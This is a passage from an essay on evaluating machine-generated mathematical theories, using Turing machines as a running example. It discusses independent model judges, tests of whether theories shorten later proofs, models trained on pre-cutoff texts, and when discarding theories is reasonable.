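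A definition may deserve a small reward for an earlier sign, which is that it matches a construction in a distant branch of mathematics. Bessis discovered that the definition he is proudest of was essentially equivalent to such a construction while he was polishing it. A program could search for these matches as soon as a definition appears. If Turing's definition had appeared in 1900, the program would have found no match, because Church and Post had not yet written theirs, but it could still have compared variants such as a two-tape machine.

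### Judges with different tastes

Language-model judges tend to agree with one another, so adding more of them may not help much. Suppose instead that two judges make independent mistakes, each with the error rates of the filter that misses half of the unfamiliar theories.

Keeping every theory that either judge likes would keep 3.75 of the five unfamiliar theories on average, instead of 2.5. It would also nearly double the number of worthless theories kept, to about 19,900. Readers with time for 1,000 theories would then find about 0.19 unfamiliar theories on average, down from 0.25.

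Keeping only what both judges like would leave about 100 worthless theories, four familiar valuable ones and 1.25 unfamiliar valuable ones. Readers could go through them all, so they would find five times as many unfamiliar valuable theories as with one judge. This gain depends on the judges making independent mistakes. If they share a taste, the second judge mostly repeats the first one's decisions and the benefit disappears.

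Turing machines would probably have failed a test that required judges to agree. In 1900 a logician who knew Frege's work might have liked the theory, but a number theorist would have had little reason to. A better rule for such cases would give each of ten different judges 100 of the 1,000 readings to use as they chose. One enthusiast could then save a theory from neglect, as Liouville did for Galois's. However, judges with bad taste would waste their share, and nobody could be sure at first which judges those were.

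### Theories that shorten later proofs

A more objective test would give a prover the same problems with and without access to a theory, and check whether the theory leads to shorter proofs or proofs that take less computation to find. The problems should be newer than the theory, and the comparison should count the theory's own length. Otherwise a machine could do well with a theory that is only a list of answers to known problems.

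For Turing machines, the result would have depended on the prover's strength. Hilbert posed his tenth problem, about equations in whole numbers, within months of the parcel's arrival, but people didn't settle it until 1970, using the theory of computation. A weak prover would have gained nothing from the theory. A very strong one might have used its definition of a procedure, which mathematicians had lacked, to solve the problem seventy years early.

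This test takes a lot of computation, since trying a million theories on a thousand problems would require a billion runs. Giving the prover bundles of 1,000 theories would reduce that to a million, but the prover might overlook the useful theory in a bundle. The test also favours theories that help with existing questions. People value Turing machines in large part for the new questions they raised, such as how long a computation must take, and a shorter proof of an older theorem would not reflect this.

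### Testing judges that do not know the future

Researchers could measure how often judges miss valuable but unfamiliar theories by using judges who do not know which theories later succeeded. They could train a language model only on texts from before a certain date, ask it to develop new theories, and mix any that match later discoveries with worthless ones. Other models with the same cut-off date would then choose which theories to keep. The share of the matching theories they kept would replace the invented 50% in the earlier example.

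Apparently nobody has run the whole experiment, but researchers have tried parts of it. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking whether an AI system can rediscover known scientific breakthroughs. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a cheaper substitute for training a model only on text from before a discovery. They altered models to suppress their knowledge of a well-known algorithm, then asked them to reinvent it. The models failed to reinvent nearly half of the algorithms and did best on those with simple ideas. Some knowledge probably survived the suppression, so Zhao and colleagues treat the success rate as an approximate upper limit.

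*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* reports the closest test of judgement. A language model had to choose which of two theories reinterpreted an older description instead of adding to it. Three of the five cases came from the history of physics, such as Einstein's relativity against Hendrik Lorentz's account of the aether, and the researchers invented the other two. The model chose correctly 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when the names were disguised. Even then it recognised relativity every time, apparently from the formula. Five cases are too few for a general conclusion, but they show that a model's memory of history can easily be mistaken for good judgement.

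Dated training should prevent this if the texts really are old. *Introducing talkie*, which describes the model trained on texts from before 1931, shows how difficult that is to ensure. Old books exist only as scans, and training on text from ordinary scanning software gave only 30% of the performance that human transcriptions gave with the same amount of computing. Newer AI transcription made fewer mistakes but sometimes inserted modern facts. Talkie's training texts were also mainly in English, whereas much of the mathematics of 1900 was in German or French.

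*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) gives a way to check whether later material has leaked into a model's training texts. The researchers asked models about 2,344 historical events between 1700 and 2025. A correct answer about an event after a model's cut-off date suggests a leak. A mathematical version could ask for solutions to problems that were still open at that date.

A more recent cut-off would make it easier to collect enough mathematics. *SciTBERT* (2026) describes 13 models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained on scientific papers, patents and web pages from that year or earlier. They are not built to discuss or rate theories, but a researcher could train the 2015 model to recognise work that people valued before 2015 and then test it on concepts that succeeded later. Many small cases would be better evidence about judges in general than the single case of Turing machines.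 But the series covers only 13 years, and the successful concepts would again be ones that somebody eventually recognised.

According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), tests with a cut-off date are stronger evidence than rediscovery alone, but tests on open problems are stronger still. To test judges this way, researchers would record the judges' ratings of new theories now and compare them with the theories people use in 2046. The ratings would have to stay secret, because a high rating could itself make a theory popular. The answers would not exist yet, so they could not leak to the judges, but the researchers would have to wait twenty years for the results.

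### The case for throwing theories away

All these measures take time and computing that could go into other mathematics. Suppose an expert needs one day to read each of the 10,009 theories that passed the original filter. At 250 working days a year, reading them all would take 40 years and uncover nine valuable theories. If the same expert could produce one equally valuable theory in less than four years, leaving the 10,009 unread would be better.

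Losing a theory also matters less if somebody can easily find it again. Logicians in the 1930s reached the theory of computation by several routes, so destroying the parcel of 1900 would only have delayed its discovery. With machines, the delay may be even shorter. If a system produces a theory in an hour, a better system can probably produce it again once somebody has a use for it, and might explain it more clearly.

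Developers can reasonably discard theories freely when they take little computing to produce. They could delete the output but keep the program, its settings and the random numbers it used, so that they could repeat the run exactly. This would work only as long as somebody could still run the program. Recovering a theory that took months of computing would take as much computing as the original run, so those theories are worth storing in full, even if every judge finds them dull.
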